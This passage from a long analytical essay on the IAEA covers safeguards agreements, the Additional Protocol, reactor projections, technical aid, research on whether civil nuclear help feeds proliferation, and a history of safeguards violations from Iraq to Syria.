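where E is the plant's stock or its annual throughput, whichever is greater. For plutonium, E is simply the weight in kilograms. (No such plant has a ceiling below 450 person-days.) A reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kg a year could therefore receive about 2,700 person-days of inspection, the work of nine inspectors at 300 days each. Because of the square root, a plant four times as large gets only twice the inspection, although its measurement error in kilograms is likely to be four times as large. In practice the ceilings are generous, since the average site today sees inspectors on about eleven days a year. The restriction to strategic points mattered more, because it kept inspectors' attention on the material that the state had declared.

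The model text also left a gap for military uses other than bombs. A state can withdraw nuclear material from safeguards to fuel a submarine if it first makes an arrangement with the Agency. No country has yet done so, but Australia and Brazil both plan nuclear-powered submarines, and the Agency is still discussing the terms with such states, according to the EU's June 2026 statement.

Western Europe, which already had inspectors from Euratom, the regional nuclear authority, held out longer. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany had signed the NPT in 1969 but, the IAEA reported, would ratify it only after a satisfactory agreement between the Agency and Euratom. *Briefing background paper for Australian delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* records that Australia wanted the same rules for everyone and treated the Euratom question as urgent. According to the CIA (1972),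 West German industrialists insisted that the Agency only verify Euratom's work, because they thought rigorous inspections would put them at a disadvantage to competitors in countries such as France, which had not joined the treaty. Seven rounds of talks between the Agency and Euratom began in November 1971 and produced a text the next summer. Euratom kept its inspectors, and the Agency agreed to check their findings and avoid duplicating their work. Japan asked for terms no worse than Euratom's and ratified the treaty in 1976. The Euratom and Japanese agreements both came into force in 1977.

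### The Additional Protocol

The committee had given the Agency a legal duty to ensure that safeguards covered all of a state's material, including any the state had failed to declare, and had kept the Agency's right to carry out "special inspections" elsewhere in the country. For twenty years, the Agency made little use of these powers. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared plants, and the Board had to decide whether the Agency needed new powers or just had to be more willing to use the ones it had.

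In 1993 the IAEA began a reform plan known as Programme 93+2, which was meant to take two years and finish in time for the 1995 conference that would decide whether to extend the NPT. The staff divided the proposals into those that existing agreements already allowed, such as taking swipe samples at places inspectors could already visit, and those that needed fresh consent. The Board endorsed the first group in 1995. The second took another two years and became the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997, whose principal author, Laura Rockwood, is one of Mayhew's co-authors. The protocol required wider reporting and gave inspectors new rights of access. Mayhew and colleagues mention that it also brought practical changes, such as multiple-entry visas, so that inspectors no longer had to apply before each trip.

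Germany, Japan and several other industrial states again objected to the burden and pointed out that the weapon states would carry less of it. The compromise kept the new access but limited how inspectors could use it. They may not make these visits mechanically or systematically, and sampling over wide areas needs separate approval from the Board. Most importantly, the protocol was voluntary. The weapon states promised protocols of their own but could choose which measures to accept.

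Some governments wanted to go further, and in 2005 the Board set up another committee on safeguards. Its members disagreed about whether new measures were necessary, and even those in favor produced few workable ideas. The dispute over Iran made agreement harder. The committee closed in 2007, having achieved almost nothing.

### The countries with little to inspect

The small quantities protocol dates from the 1970s, when it seemed wasteful to send inspectors to countries with almost no nuclear material. The original text suspended the Agency's right to inspect, so the Agency had to take a state's word that it qualified.

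The weakness drew attention in 2005, when Saudi Arabia, a rich country in a tense region, asked for the old protocol. Western governments urged it to accept inspections anyway. Saudi Arabia declined, and the Board approved the request in June because the rules allowed it. Three months later the Board declared the old protocol a weakness in the safeguards system and revised it. Under the revised protocol, a state must submit an initial inventory, report plans for a nuclear plant early and admit inspectors. A state that has or plans such a plant no longer qualifies.

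Every existing holder had to agree to the change individually, and by September 2020, fifteen years later, 31 had not. Grossi wrote to all of them that month, warning that the Agency would find it increasingly hard to draw conclusions about them. The Agency has since stopped drawing those conclusions. The number of holdouts fell to 15 by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA, and Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol that year. Withholding conclusions takes no Agency resources, and it seems to have helped where years of requests had not, although the letters and visits may also have helped. Most of the remaining states have small administrations and little reason to hurry.

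### The quarrel over judging whole states

States have also disputed how the Agency applies existing agreements. By 2012 it was preparing to extend its state-level method to all states under safeguards. Under this method, analysts plan inspections around a country's possible routes to a bomb. Russia led the opposition, and Argentina, Brazil, Iran and others shared its concerns. Critics said that staff were replacing uniform rules with their own judgement, that foreign intelligence services could influence that judgement by supplying information, and that the Board had never approved the change.

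Yukiya Amano, then Director General, answered with a report in 2013 and, after a year of consultations, a much longer supplement in 2014. He promised in the supplement that the method would create no new rights or duties and would rely on objective factors. The General Conference welcomed these clarifications, and the staff kept their method. The IAEA has since explained the latest version to 25 members of the Board and asked for their views, and it repeated in its 2025 report that existing rights and obligations do not change. The refined method still applies only to countries with the broader conclusion, and the Agency is working on a version for the others.

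### How long reform takes

| New rule | Event that exposed the need | Time to the rule | Time to wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement, 1971 | The NPT comes into force, 1970 | 1 year | 6 years, until the agreements with Euratom and Japan took effect |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Discovery of Iraq's programme, 1991 | 6 years | About 13 years, until half the NPT's members without nuclear weapons had one |
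| Revised small quantities protocol, 2005 | The same discovery, 1991 | 14 years | Nearly 20 years, by which time 86 of 99 holders had it |

The starting dates are debatable. Nobody in 1991 was thinking mainly about countries with no reactors, and starting the third row with the Saudi request would reduce the delay to months. But adoption has taken longer than negotiation in every row. After the discovery in Iraq, it took about 19 years for half the treaty's members without nuclear weapons to accept the Additional Protocol, while the Agency's planners consider five years or more a long time for a country to take to get a bomb.

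The comprehensive safeguards agreement came quickly because the NPT required it and set a deadline, but there was no penalty for missing it. Somalia joined the treaty in 1970 and brought its safeguards agreement into force in 2026, more than half a century late.

### Who is covered

The NPT has 191 parties, of which 186 are not recognised nuclear-weapon states. Guinea and Somalia brought comprehensive safeguards agreements into force this year, which appears to leave Equatorial Guinea as the only one of the 186 without an agreement in force, though the IAEA Board has approved the text of one. Both counts include North Korea, because many governments do not accept that it validly left the treaty, but it has admitted no inspectors since 2009.

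*IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026), a June statement to the Board by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, reports that 140 states have both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. Those 140 are three-quarters of the 186 states, and the 75 that received the broader conclusion for 2025 are two-fifths.

These totals count Germany and Tuvalu equally. IAEA figures show that in mid-2025, 99 states had small quantities protocols, more than half of all states with comprehensive agreements. Signing meant some paperwork for these states and gave inspectors very little to look at. Adoption by countries with large nuclear industries is better evidence of agreement, and most of them, including Japan, South Korea, Canada and the EU's members, have accepted the Additional Protocol.

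States have stayed outside the Additional Protocol for different reasons. Brazil and Argentina inspect each other through a joint agency, ABACC, and consider that sufficient. Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge designs and its submarine project, and its defence strategy rules out further restrictions until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament. Egypt refuses to take on more duties while Israel stays outside the NPT. Saudi Arabia, which wants nuclear power and has not ruled out enriching uranium, has long resisted American requests to sign the protocol. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

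Egypt's complaint goes back to 1995, when Arab governments agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely as part of a package that included a resolution on the Middle East. The resolution called for Israel to place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, an angry commentary, former Agency official Tariq Rauf (2026) points out that none of the resolution's demands has been met in 31 years.

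### Those with lighter duties

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards under "voluntary offer" agreements, which took effect between 1978 and 1989. Each state gives the IAEA a list of civil plants, and the IAEA chooses a few to inspect. The state can remove a plant from the list or withdraw material. For these five states, the IAEA therefore concludes each year that material in selected facilities stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements".

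These countries already have bombs, so inspections there could hardly show that they are not making any. The offers addressed the commercial complaint of West Germany and Japan, and they let inspectors practise on large, modern plants. They do much less to address the complaint about fairness, because a state that can withdraw its material at will has accepted no real limit.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and still have agreements of the 1965 type, which cover only particular items. These include Chinese-supplied power reactors in Pakistan and a small American-supplied research reactor in Israel. Israel's agreement does not cover its reactor at Dimona, where outside experts believe the country made the plutonium for its weapons. India put more of its civil reactors under safeguards after a 2008 deal that reopened foreign nuclear trade to it, and it has a limited Additional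 Protocol, but it kept other reactors outside safeguards. In 2024 all three countries were producing or maintaining nuclear weapons in other facilities, but the Agency concluded that the safeguarded items had remained in peaceful activities.

India calls the NPT discriminatory because it divides states by whether they had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967. Pakistan will not give up its nuclear weapons while India has them. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons and says regional peace must come before disarmament.

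### What governments agree on

Belfield praises the Agency for getting states to agree to safeguards, and that praise holds up well for declared material. Nearly every country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons has agreed to let foreign inspectors count its uranium and plutonium. This was a radical idea in 1960, when 43 governments voted to inspect small reactors. Superpower arms control took much longer to get there. Mayhew and colleagues show that American and Soviet missile agreements relied on satellites and other national means of verification until the INF Treaty introduced on-site inspections in 1987. Mayhew and colleagues think safeguards came earlier because civil plants are less sensitive than military ones.

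States agree much less on the search for undeclared activity. The EU and Japan both told the Board in June that a comprehensive agreement plus an Additional Protocol is "the current verification standard". Japan's delegate said he wanted to emphasise this after listening to the morning's debate, so someone had presumably disputed it. According to General Conference resolutions, concluding a protocol is each state's sovereign decision, and the protocol is a legal obligation only once in force. Many non-aligned countries hold to that distinction because they fear that a voluntary measure described as a standard will soon become a condition of trade. They have some grounds for this fear, because the main supplier countries have asked buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology for an Additional Protocol since 2011, with an alternative that suits Argentina and Brazil.

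There is no consensus at all that the present division of duties is fair.

At the NPT Review Conference in New York, from 27 April to 22 May 2026, states broadly agreed that safeguards were important but disagreed over text about a particular country. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft on 6 May. Most delegations praised its passage on the importance of safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). But Iran objected to criticism of its safeguards record, and the United States objected to a paragraph expressing concern about attacks on Iranian nuclear plants, some of which it had carried out.

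Drafters dealt with this by leaving things out of successive drafts. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, found that the third revision replaced both the call for a diplomatic solution and the wording on Iran's undeclared nuclear material with a sentence that Iran can "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the last draft also omitted North Korea, apparently because of Russian objections. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence about Iran, and Iran would not accept it. Viet never put the document forward for adoption.

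The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, but the earlier two had broken down over other issues, a proposed Middle East conference and a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records the EU's regret that the language on safeguards was not stronger. Inspectors' rights come from each state's agreement with the Agency, so they would have been the same even if the conference had adopted a strong text. But supporters of the Additional Protocol lost a chance to have the whole membership endorse it, and the next review conference is not until 2031.

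## Has the Agency spread nuclear energy, and has its help fed weapons programmes?

The other half of the NPT bargain was help with nuclear technology. Belfield counts the spread of nuclear energy among the Agency's successes, but the Agency has had much less influence on the number of nuclear power stations than in other areas. It helps hospitals, farms and water authorities use radiation, writes safety standards, and advises governments that want a first reactor.

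### Power stations

World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections* reports that 417 reactors were operating at the end of 2024, with a combined capacity of 377 gigawatts (GW). A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the industry's trade body in World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). KSL's *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* reports that Grossi told the UN General Assembly in October 2026 that this was 10 per cent of the world's electricity and a quarter of its low-carbon electricity. The nuclear share is actually below 9 per cent, because the world now generates more than 31,000 terawatt-hours a year. That is about half the share at its peak in the mid-1990s. Nuclear output has stayed roughly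 level for twenty years while demand for electricity has grown.

In 1974, during the oil crisis, the Agency forecast as much as 4,450 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. The world had about 350 GW that year, less than a twelfth of the forecast. Planners had assumed that electricity use would keep doubling every decade and that reactors would get cheaper as companies built more of them. Neither happened, and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 made new plants harder to approve. National governments made similar mistakes, but the Agency's error is still a reason for caution about its current projections.

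Those projections come as a low and a high case. IAEA staff reviewed operating reactors, possible licence renewals, planned closures and plausible new projects for *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power Estimates for the Period up to 2050* (2025). The low case assumes present trends in markets and technology continue. It gives 561 GW in 2050, against 992 GW in the high case, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA again raises global nuclear power projections* (2025). In September 2026 the Agency raised the high case to 1,045 GW, its sixth increase in six years, according to *国际原子能机构连续第六年上调全球核电增长预期* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

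In 2020 the high case for 2050 was 715 GW, so the projection has grown by almost half while actual capacity has hardly changed. To get from today's level to 1,045 GW by 2050, the world would have to add about 27 GW a year, besides replacing closed plants. It added around 30 GW a year at its peak in the mid-1980s and has rarely added more than 10 since 1990. The 62 reactors under construction at the end of 2024 would supply less than two and a half years of growth at the required pace. Small modular reactors, which companies would build in factories to a standard design, made up 24 per cent of new capacity in the 2025 edition's high case, but hardly any exist yet.

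Industry figures are higher still. The World Nuclear Association's *Global outlook for nuclear capacity goals* (2026) gives a total of 1,467 GW for 2050. It assumes that most existing reactors run for up to 80 years and that governments complete every proposed reactor and meet every national target. The total is useful as a summary of governments' stated ambitions, but it is a poor guide to how much capacity they will build.

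### How much of this is the Agency's doing?

The Agency has probably not done much to spread nuclear energy. The United States, France, the Soviet Union and later China built most of the world's reactors through national programmes, which would have gone ahead without it. China had 62.5 GW in operation at the end of 2025, a sixth of the world total, and accounts for nearly half of current construction. Countries that import reactors buy them from a handful of American, Chinese, French, Russian and South Korean companies, usually with loans from the seller's government.

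The Agency does more for newcomers. Under its "Milestones" approach, a country works through 19 issues, including nuclear law, the electricity grid and waste, in three phases: deciding whether to have nuclear power, preparing to invite bids, and building the plant. When a government asks, a team of Agency staff and foreign experts visits and checks the country's preparations against the list. Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Niger, Nigeria, Sudan and Uganda had hosted such reviews. None of the seven has a power reactor. A review may still be useful if it persuades a government to wait, but that would not spread nuclear energy.

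Only three countries started up a first power reactor between 2000 and 2024. Iran and Belarus bought theirs from Russia, and the United Arab Emirates bought theirs from South Korea. The Emirates are often cited as a model of the Agency's approach, and its advisers did help them set up a regulator. The Agency helped them run their nuclear programme properly, but their leaders had already decided to have one. They signed the contract in December 2009, and the Agency's review team first visited in January 2011.

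Financing may be better evidence of the Agency's influence. The World Bank lent money for one nuclear plant, in Italy in 1959, and then refused to finance any more. Grossi campaigned against this policy for years, and in June 2025 the Bank dropped it and signed a partnership with the Agency. The United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, was also pushing for this change, so it is hard to tell how much Grossi's campaign mattered.

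### Why the Agency never became a fuel supplier

In the 1950s, the United States offered 5,000 kg of U-235 to the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had proposed, the Soviet Union offered 50 kg and Britain offered 20 kg. Very little of this was ever transferred. Prospectors found plenty of uranium, so there was no shortage for an international pool to manage. Selling directly also let suppliers choose their customers, win reactor orders and attach their own conditions.

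The idea returned when governments began to worry about enrichment plants. A country with a few power reactors can say that it needs its own plant in case a supplier cuts it off for political reasons. A guaranteed reserve of fuel would weaken that excuse. A committee of member states discussed guarantees from 1980 to 1987 and agreed on nothing. The discovery of Iran's enrichment programme revived the proposal. The investor Warren Buffett pledged $50 million, governments added about $100 million, and the Board approved a fuel bank in December 2010. Many developing countries feared that rich countries would later cite the bank as a reason to deny them enrichment. The rules therefore do not require customers to give up any rights.

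The bank opened in Kazakhstan and received its uranium in 2019. It holds about 90 tonnes, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. Buyers pay the market price. To be eligible, a country must have lost its normal supply for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial, and must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with no unresolved question before the Board. No country has yet drawn on the bank. It could still be useful as insurance, but its purpose was to make countries less interested in enrichment, and it did not have that effect on Iran.

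### Hospitals, farms and safety

Technical cooperation is the Agency's programme of equipment, training and advice. In 2024, Grossi reported, it supported 151 countries and territories with €135.4 million, an average of about €900,000 each. It paid for 1,783 fellowships and scientific visits, and more than 3,700 people attended its training courses. Health and nutrition received the largest share, followed by food and farming. Members met 95 per cent of the target for voluntary contributions to the main fund that year.

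Some of this work has plainly succeeded. In the 1990s the Agency helped Zanzibar rid its main island of the tsetse fly, which kills cattle, by breeding large numbers of males, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them. Wild females that mate with sterile males have no offspring, so the population collapses if enough sterile males keep arriving. The result was easy to verify because trappers stopped catching flies.

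The Agency's effect on cancer treatment is harder to judge. Nearly half of cancer patients need radiotherapy, according to *IAEA Unveils 2024 Annual Report* (Midgley, 2025), and many countries have few machines or none. More than 90 members have asked for help under the Agency's Rays of Hope programme. By mid-2025 the programme had provided radiotherapy machines to Kenya, Malawi and Niger, scanners to Benin and Senegal, and breast-screening equipment in Latin America. Each machine can treat hundreds of patients a year if the hospital has staff, spare parts and reliable power. But the Agency's reports mostly count deliveries and trainees, so they don't show how many patients received treatment they would otherwise have missed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits public spending for Congress, made a similar complaint in 2009 about how the Agency measured the results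 of technical cooperation.

The Agency's safety work probably matters more to the nuclear industry than anything else it does outside safeguards. Five months after Chernobyl, its members adopted two treaties, one requiring early warning of accidents and one on emergency help. Many national regulators base their rules on the Agency's safety standards, although these bind a state only where the Agency is providing assistance. Its review teams inspect plants and regulators on request, but governments can ignore their advice. In 2007 one team told Japan to sort out the overlapping roles of its two nuclear safety bodies, but Japan did so only after the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

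The Agency can also supply facts that rival governments will accept, or at least find harder to dismiss. When Japan began releasing treated water from Fukushima into the sea, China objected strongly. In April 2025 the Agency brought Chinese, Russian, South Korean and Swiss experts to take their own samples alongside its staff. The Agency has also kept experts at Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia plant since 2022. They report on power cuts and damage but cannot stop the shelling.

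### Does civil nuclear help spread the bomb?

Critics have argued since 1946 that civil nuclear programmes bring weapons closer. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) sorts their arguments into three. The first is that a civil programme gives a country trained people, reactors and perhaps a way to make bomb material. The second is that it may create a nuclear establishment that lobbies for a bomb to increase its budget and prestige. The third is that it provides an innocent explanation for buying sensitive equipment.

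In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested whether civil nuclear help feeds weapons programmes, using more than 2,000 cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, particularly if they also faced security threats. This applied even to help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist and urged the main suppliers to reconsider their practices.

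This link may not be causal, for two reasons. First, a government that already wants the option of a bomb has good reason to sign more agreements, in which case the ambition led to the agreements. Second, suppliers are selective about whom they help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann himself found very little sign that concern about proliferation guided their choices. He argued that they mostly use nuclear help to strengthen allies and build ties with their enemies' enemies. Such countries tend to be in dangerous regions, which gives them a reason to want nuclear weapons with or without help. Researchers can adjust for known rivalries and alliances, but they cannot fully measure how threatened a government feels.

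*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) responded to Fuhrmann in the same journal, and he replied there. In his own research, Matthew Kroenig attributes the danger to a much narrower class of help, which he calls sensitive assistance: enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. If he is right, selling a country a reprocessing plant is far more dangerous than training its radiologists, which poses little risk.

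Fuhrmann's agreements were deals between governments, so his results do not directly concern the Agency. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the Agency's own technical cooperation projects since 1972. They expected some kinds of project to make a weapons programme cheaper and therefore more likely. They found a large and statistically significant link between decisions to seek nuclear weapons and projects related to the fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel.

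This is the most direct evidence against the Agency, but it has the same weakness as Fuhrmann's, perhaps in a worse form. Countries propose their own projects, and a government that already wanted a bomb would naturally ask for help with uranium. Only about a dozen countries have started weapons programmes since 1972, so a few such cases could produce the whole result. Even then, the finding would be useful, because the Agency could alert its inspectors to unusual requests for fuel-cycle help.

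### What happens when countries build power reactors

Miller asked a narrower question than Fuhrmann. He looked only at countries that had a power reactor running or under construction, and left out research reactors and agreements on paper. The difference is large, because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a reactor.

He took each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 as one observation, and counted a weapons programme as having started when a government took a serious step, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use. He gives the rates as percentages, from which one can work out the number of cases:

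| Country's situation | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| One running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

The two comparisons give opposite results. Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme, but the rate was two and a half times as high once Miller included reactors under construction. The single case in the second row is Argentina, and historians disagree about whether it meant to build a bomb. One of the four cases in the last row is Iran, whose weapons programme began while work on its reactor was halted during the war with Iraq.

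Richer and more industrialised countries are more likely to build power stations and more able to build bombs, so Miller used regression models to account for such differences. He ran nine models, with three measures of nuclear energy and different sets of controls. In seven, countries with nuclear energy were less likely to seek weapons, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine. In the model least favourable to his argument, among those that adjusted for wealth and industry, a nuclear energy programme raised the odds of seeking a bomb by 40 per cent, while an industrial economy multiplied them by seven.

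Miller admits that rare events make weak tests. With 4 cases in one group and 11 in the other, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the unadjusted odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 8. The raw figures are compatible with anything from a small reduction in risk to an eightfold increase, and adding controls does not make up for the shortage of cases. Miller shows that the evidence for a strong link is poor, but not that there is no link.

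Among countries that did seek a bomb, nuclear energy programmes seem to have made little difference to success. Four of the nine countries with an energy programme succeeded (44 per cent), as did three of the eight without (38 per cent). Miller put North Korea in the second group because it had no working power programme. Moving it to the first would change the rates to 50 and 29 per cent, so the comparison is sensitive to how one country is classified.

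His explanation is more persuasive than his regressions. A power programme involves foreign companies, imported parts, large buildings and inspectors, so spies have plenty to look at and a government struggles to hide a weapons effort beside it. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq could not build a bomb by the 1990s without obtaining a large foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead pursued secret enrichment and made considerable progress.

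A power programme also gives other countries leverage, because a government caught seeking a bomb could lose the fuel for its power stations. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran power reactors but only 12 made fuel for the most common type, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters with shared rules. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to import enrichment or reprocessing technology and gave nuclear energy as the reason. In every case, the United States at least partly succeeded in stopping the sales or securing tighter safeguards.

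The three studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Power reactors bring both know-how and scrutiny, and their effects on proliferation may roughly cancel out. Work on enrichment and reprocessing brings a country much nearer to a bomb, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks in Nuclear Energy Programs* (2018) also locates the key risk in the fuel cycle. Most of the Agency's aid goes to neither enrichment nor reprocessing. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow tested how well statistical models built on one period predicted others, and found that the causes of proliferation have shifted over time. Estimates drawn largely from the Cold War may therefore be a poor guide to how a fellowship or a reactor would affect proliferation today.

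### Aid to Iran, Syria, Sudan and Cuba

The GAO reported in 2009 that the Agency had given more than $55 million in technical cooperation from 1997 to 2007 to Iran, Syria, Sudan and Cuba, all of which the US government then listed as sponsors of terrorism. That is about $1.25 million per country per year, mostly for purposes such as medicine and farming.

The auditors were more worried about how little anyone checked. American experts reviewed 1,565 proposed projects between 1998 and 2006, but saw little more than a title for nearly all of them. They found some proliferation concern in 43, and the Agency later approved 34 of those. The concerns about the 34 may have been minor, or the Agency may have dealt with them, but the State Department had kept too few records for the auditors to tell.

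Part of the problem is legal, because the Statute forbids the Agency to attach political conditions to its help. It cannot turn a country away because the United States dislikes its government. The Board can still refuse particular projects. In 2006 it declined to help Iran with a heavy-water reactor at Arak, a type well suited to making plutonium, and in 2007 it cut off 22 Iranian projects after the Security Council imposed sanctions. The Board was more lenient with Syria. In November 2008, while inspectors were investigating whether Syria had built a secret reactor, it approved a study of possible sites for a Syrian nuclear power station. The United States and some of its allies had objected, while many developing countries argued that the Agency should not punish a member over an unproven accusation.

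### Does the aid buy cooperation?

Defenders of technical cooperation say that inspection depends on accepting these risks. Most of the Agency's members have no nuclear industry and no obvious reason to pay for inspectors or vote for stricter rules. In return for their support, they get help with cancer, crops and water. Despite their criticism, Brown and Kaplow call this aid an important piece of the central bargain behind non-proliferation.

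Budget politics fit this account. Developing countries can block a budget in the General Conference, and they have long insisted that spending on safeguards should not grow at the expense of aid. In 2003 the Agency won its first substantial increase in the safeguards budget for many years, as part of a package that also raised targets for technical cooperation. Diplomats on both sides treat the two as linked, and cutting the aid would very likely lose the Agency votes.

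It is harder to find a country that accepted tighter inspection because of the aid. The Agency does not require countries to sign an Additional Protocol to receive help, and India, Israel and Pakistan receive it without having joined the NPT. Since countries get the aid anyway, it gives them little reason to accept more inspection. Commercial trade has been a stronger incentive because suppliers do attach conditions, though the Agency does not control them. The United States decided in 1978 to export nuclear goods only to countries with safeguards on all their facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992. India's 2008 deal likewise exchanged wider safeguards for foreign trade.

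Grossi has tried to use aid more directly. In June 2025 he went to Damascus, where Syria's new government promised inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to sites connected with its past nuclear work. He also signed an agreement there to help the country with farming and cancer care. In October 2026, KSL reports, he told the UN that the Agency had made "significant progress" on questions that had been open for nearly two decades. The offer of help may well have made the new government's decision easier. However, the Assad government had also received Agency aid, and it kept inspectors away from most of those sites for years. The new government badly wanted international recognition and an end to sanctions, which probably mattered more than the aid.

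## Which violations did inspectors find, and which did they miss?

In July 2026 Syria's new government wrote to tell the Agency that it had found nuclear material left by the Assad regime. Inspectors went to the site in August and confirmed about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, most of it made into fuel rods for a reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007. The Agency had been asking about that reactor since 2008 but had never located its fuel.

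Syria is one of eight countries that account for the best-known violations of comprehensive safeguards agreements.

| State | What it hid | For how long | Who raised the alarm | What inspectors then established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment and weapon design | About 9 years, to 1991 | An Iraqi defector and American intelligence, after the Gulf War | Nearly the whole programme, with special powers from the Security Council |
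| Romania | Separation of about 0.1 g of plutonium | 7 years, to 1992 | The government that replaced Ceaușescu's | The experiment took place in 1985 |
| North Korea | Earlier separation of plutonium | About 3 years, to 1992 | Inspectors | The declared history was false, but the missing amount is unknown |
| Libya | Centrifuges, imported uranium and bomb drawings | About 20 years, to 2003 | American and British intelligence, then Libya itself | Most of what Libya had bought, and from whom |
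| South Korea | Separation of under 1 g of plutonium, and enrichment of 0.2 g of uranium | 22 years and 4 years, to 2004 | Inspectors for the plutonium, the state itself for the uranium | Both experiments, and no sign that they had continued |
| Egypt | Uranium compounds and reactor experiments | Up to about 20 years, to 2004 | Agency analysts reading scientific papers | Repeated failures to report small-scale work |
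| Iran | Enrichment and related work | About 18 years, to 2002–03 | An exile group | A large undeclared programme, with some questions still open |
| Syria | A reactor, its fuel and a fuel plant | About 7 years for the reactor, over 20 for the fuel | Israeli and American intelligence for the reactor, the new government for the fuel | A reactor "very likely" (2011), then the fuel and the plant (2026) |

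The dates are approximate because some of the early experiments left few records. The cases also differ in scale. Romania's plutonium was about the size of a pinhead, while Iraq's programme employed thousands of people.

### Iraq before 1991

Before the Gulf War, inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research centre outside Baghdad, to count the fuel for its research reactors. On their last visit, in November 1990, they found all the fuel there. But in other buildings on the site, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb and had separated about five grams of plutonium. Iraqi officials later told the IAEA that nearly all their research on one method, chemical enrichment, had taken place at Tuwaitha.

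Inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings. The comprehensive agreement confined them to the points where declared material passed, as West Germany and Japan had wanted. They could have asked for a special inspection, but they had no evidence to justify one, and the Agency made little effort at the time to look for any.

Iraq enriched uranium mainly by a method that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as wasteful. Electromagnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter U-235 atoms curve more tightly, so they land in a separate collector. The machines use huge amounts of electricity. Western analysts were watching for purchases of centrifuge parts and did not expect anyone to revive the electromagnetic method.

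The Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, which the Federation of American Scientists compiled from inspection reports, Iraq responded with a declaration that covered 23 buildings at Tuwaitha, a plant that processed uranium ore, and material already under safeguards. It left out every enrichment plant and the weapons laboratory at Al Atheer. Iraqi crews had meanwhile buried most of the magnet equipment, dug it up and driven it from site to site. The first inspection team found little to examine at Tuwaitha, where bombs had hit every important building dead centre, according to a first-hand account that the IAEA published.

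A defector and American satellite images pointed the second team to the military camps that now held the equipment. At one camp, guards kept the inspectors at the front gate while a convoy left by the back. The inspectors photographed the trucks, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Within two weeks, Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme. In September another team seized many documents. Iraqi officials took most of them back for about six hours and removed the papers on weapon design, but the inspectors had kept enough to prove that Al Atheer existed to develop and produce nuclear weapons.

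In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials then told the IAEA for the first time that, soon after invading Kuwait, Iraq had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel at their next count, but that was months away, and Iraq might have had a weapon by then. Iraq still had technical problems to solve when the bombing of January 1991 ended the attempt.

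### North Korea's plutonium

The discoveries in Iraq made the Agency much more suspicious, and North Korea was the first country it inspected more closely as a result. North Korea brought its safeguards agreement into force in April 1992 and declared that it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon laboratory where it had done this.

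The samples contained a kind of clock. Plutonium from a reactor includes some of the isotope Pu-241, which decays into americium with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemists remove the americium when they separate the plutonium, and it then builds up again. After *t* years, the share of the Pu-241 that has turned into americium is

*1 − 2^(−t/14.3)*

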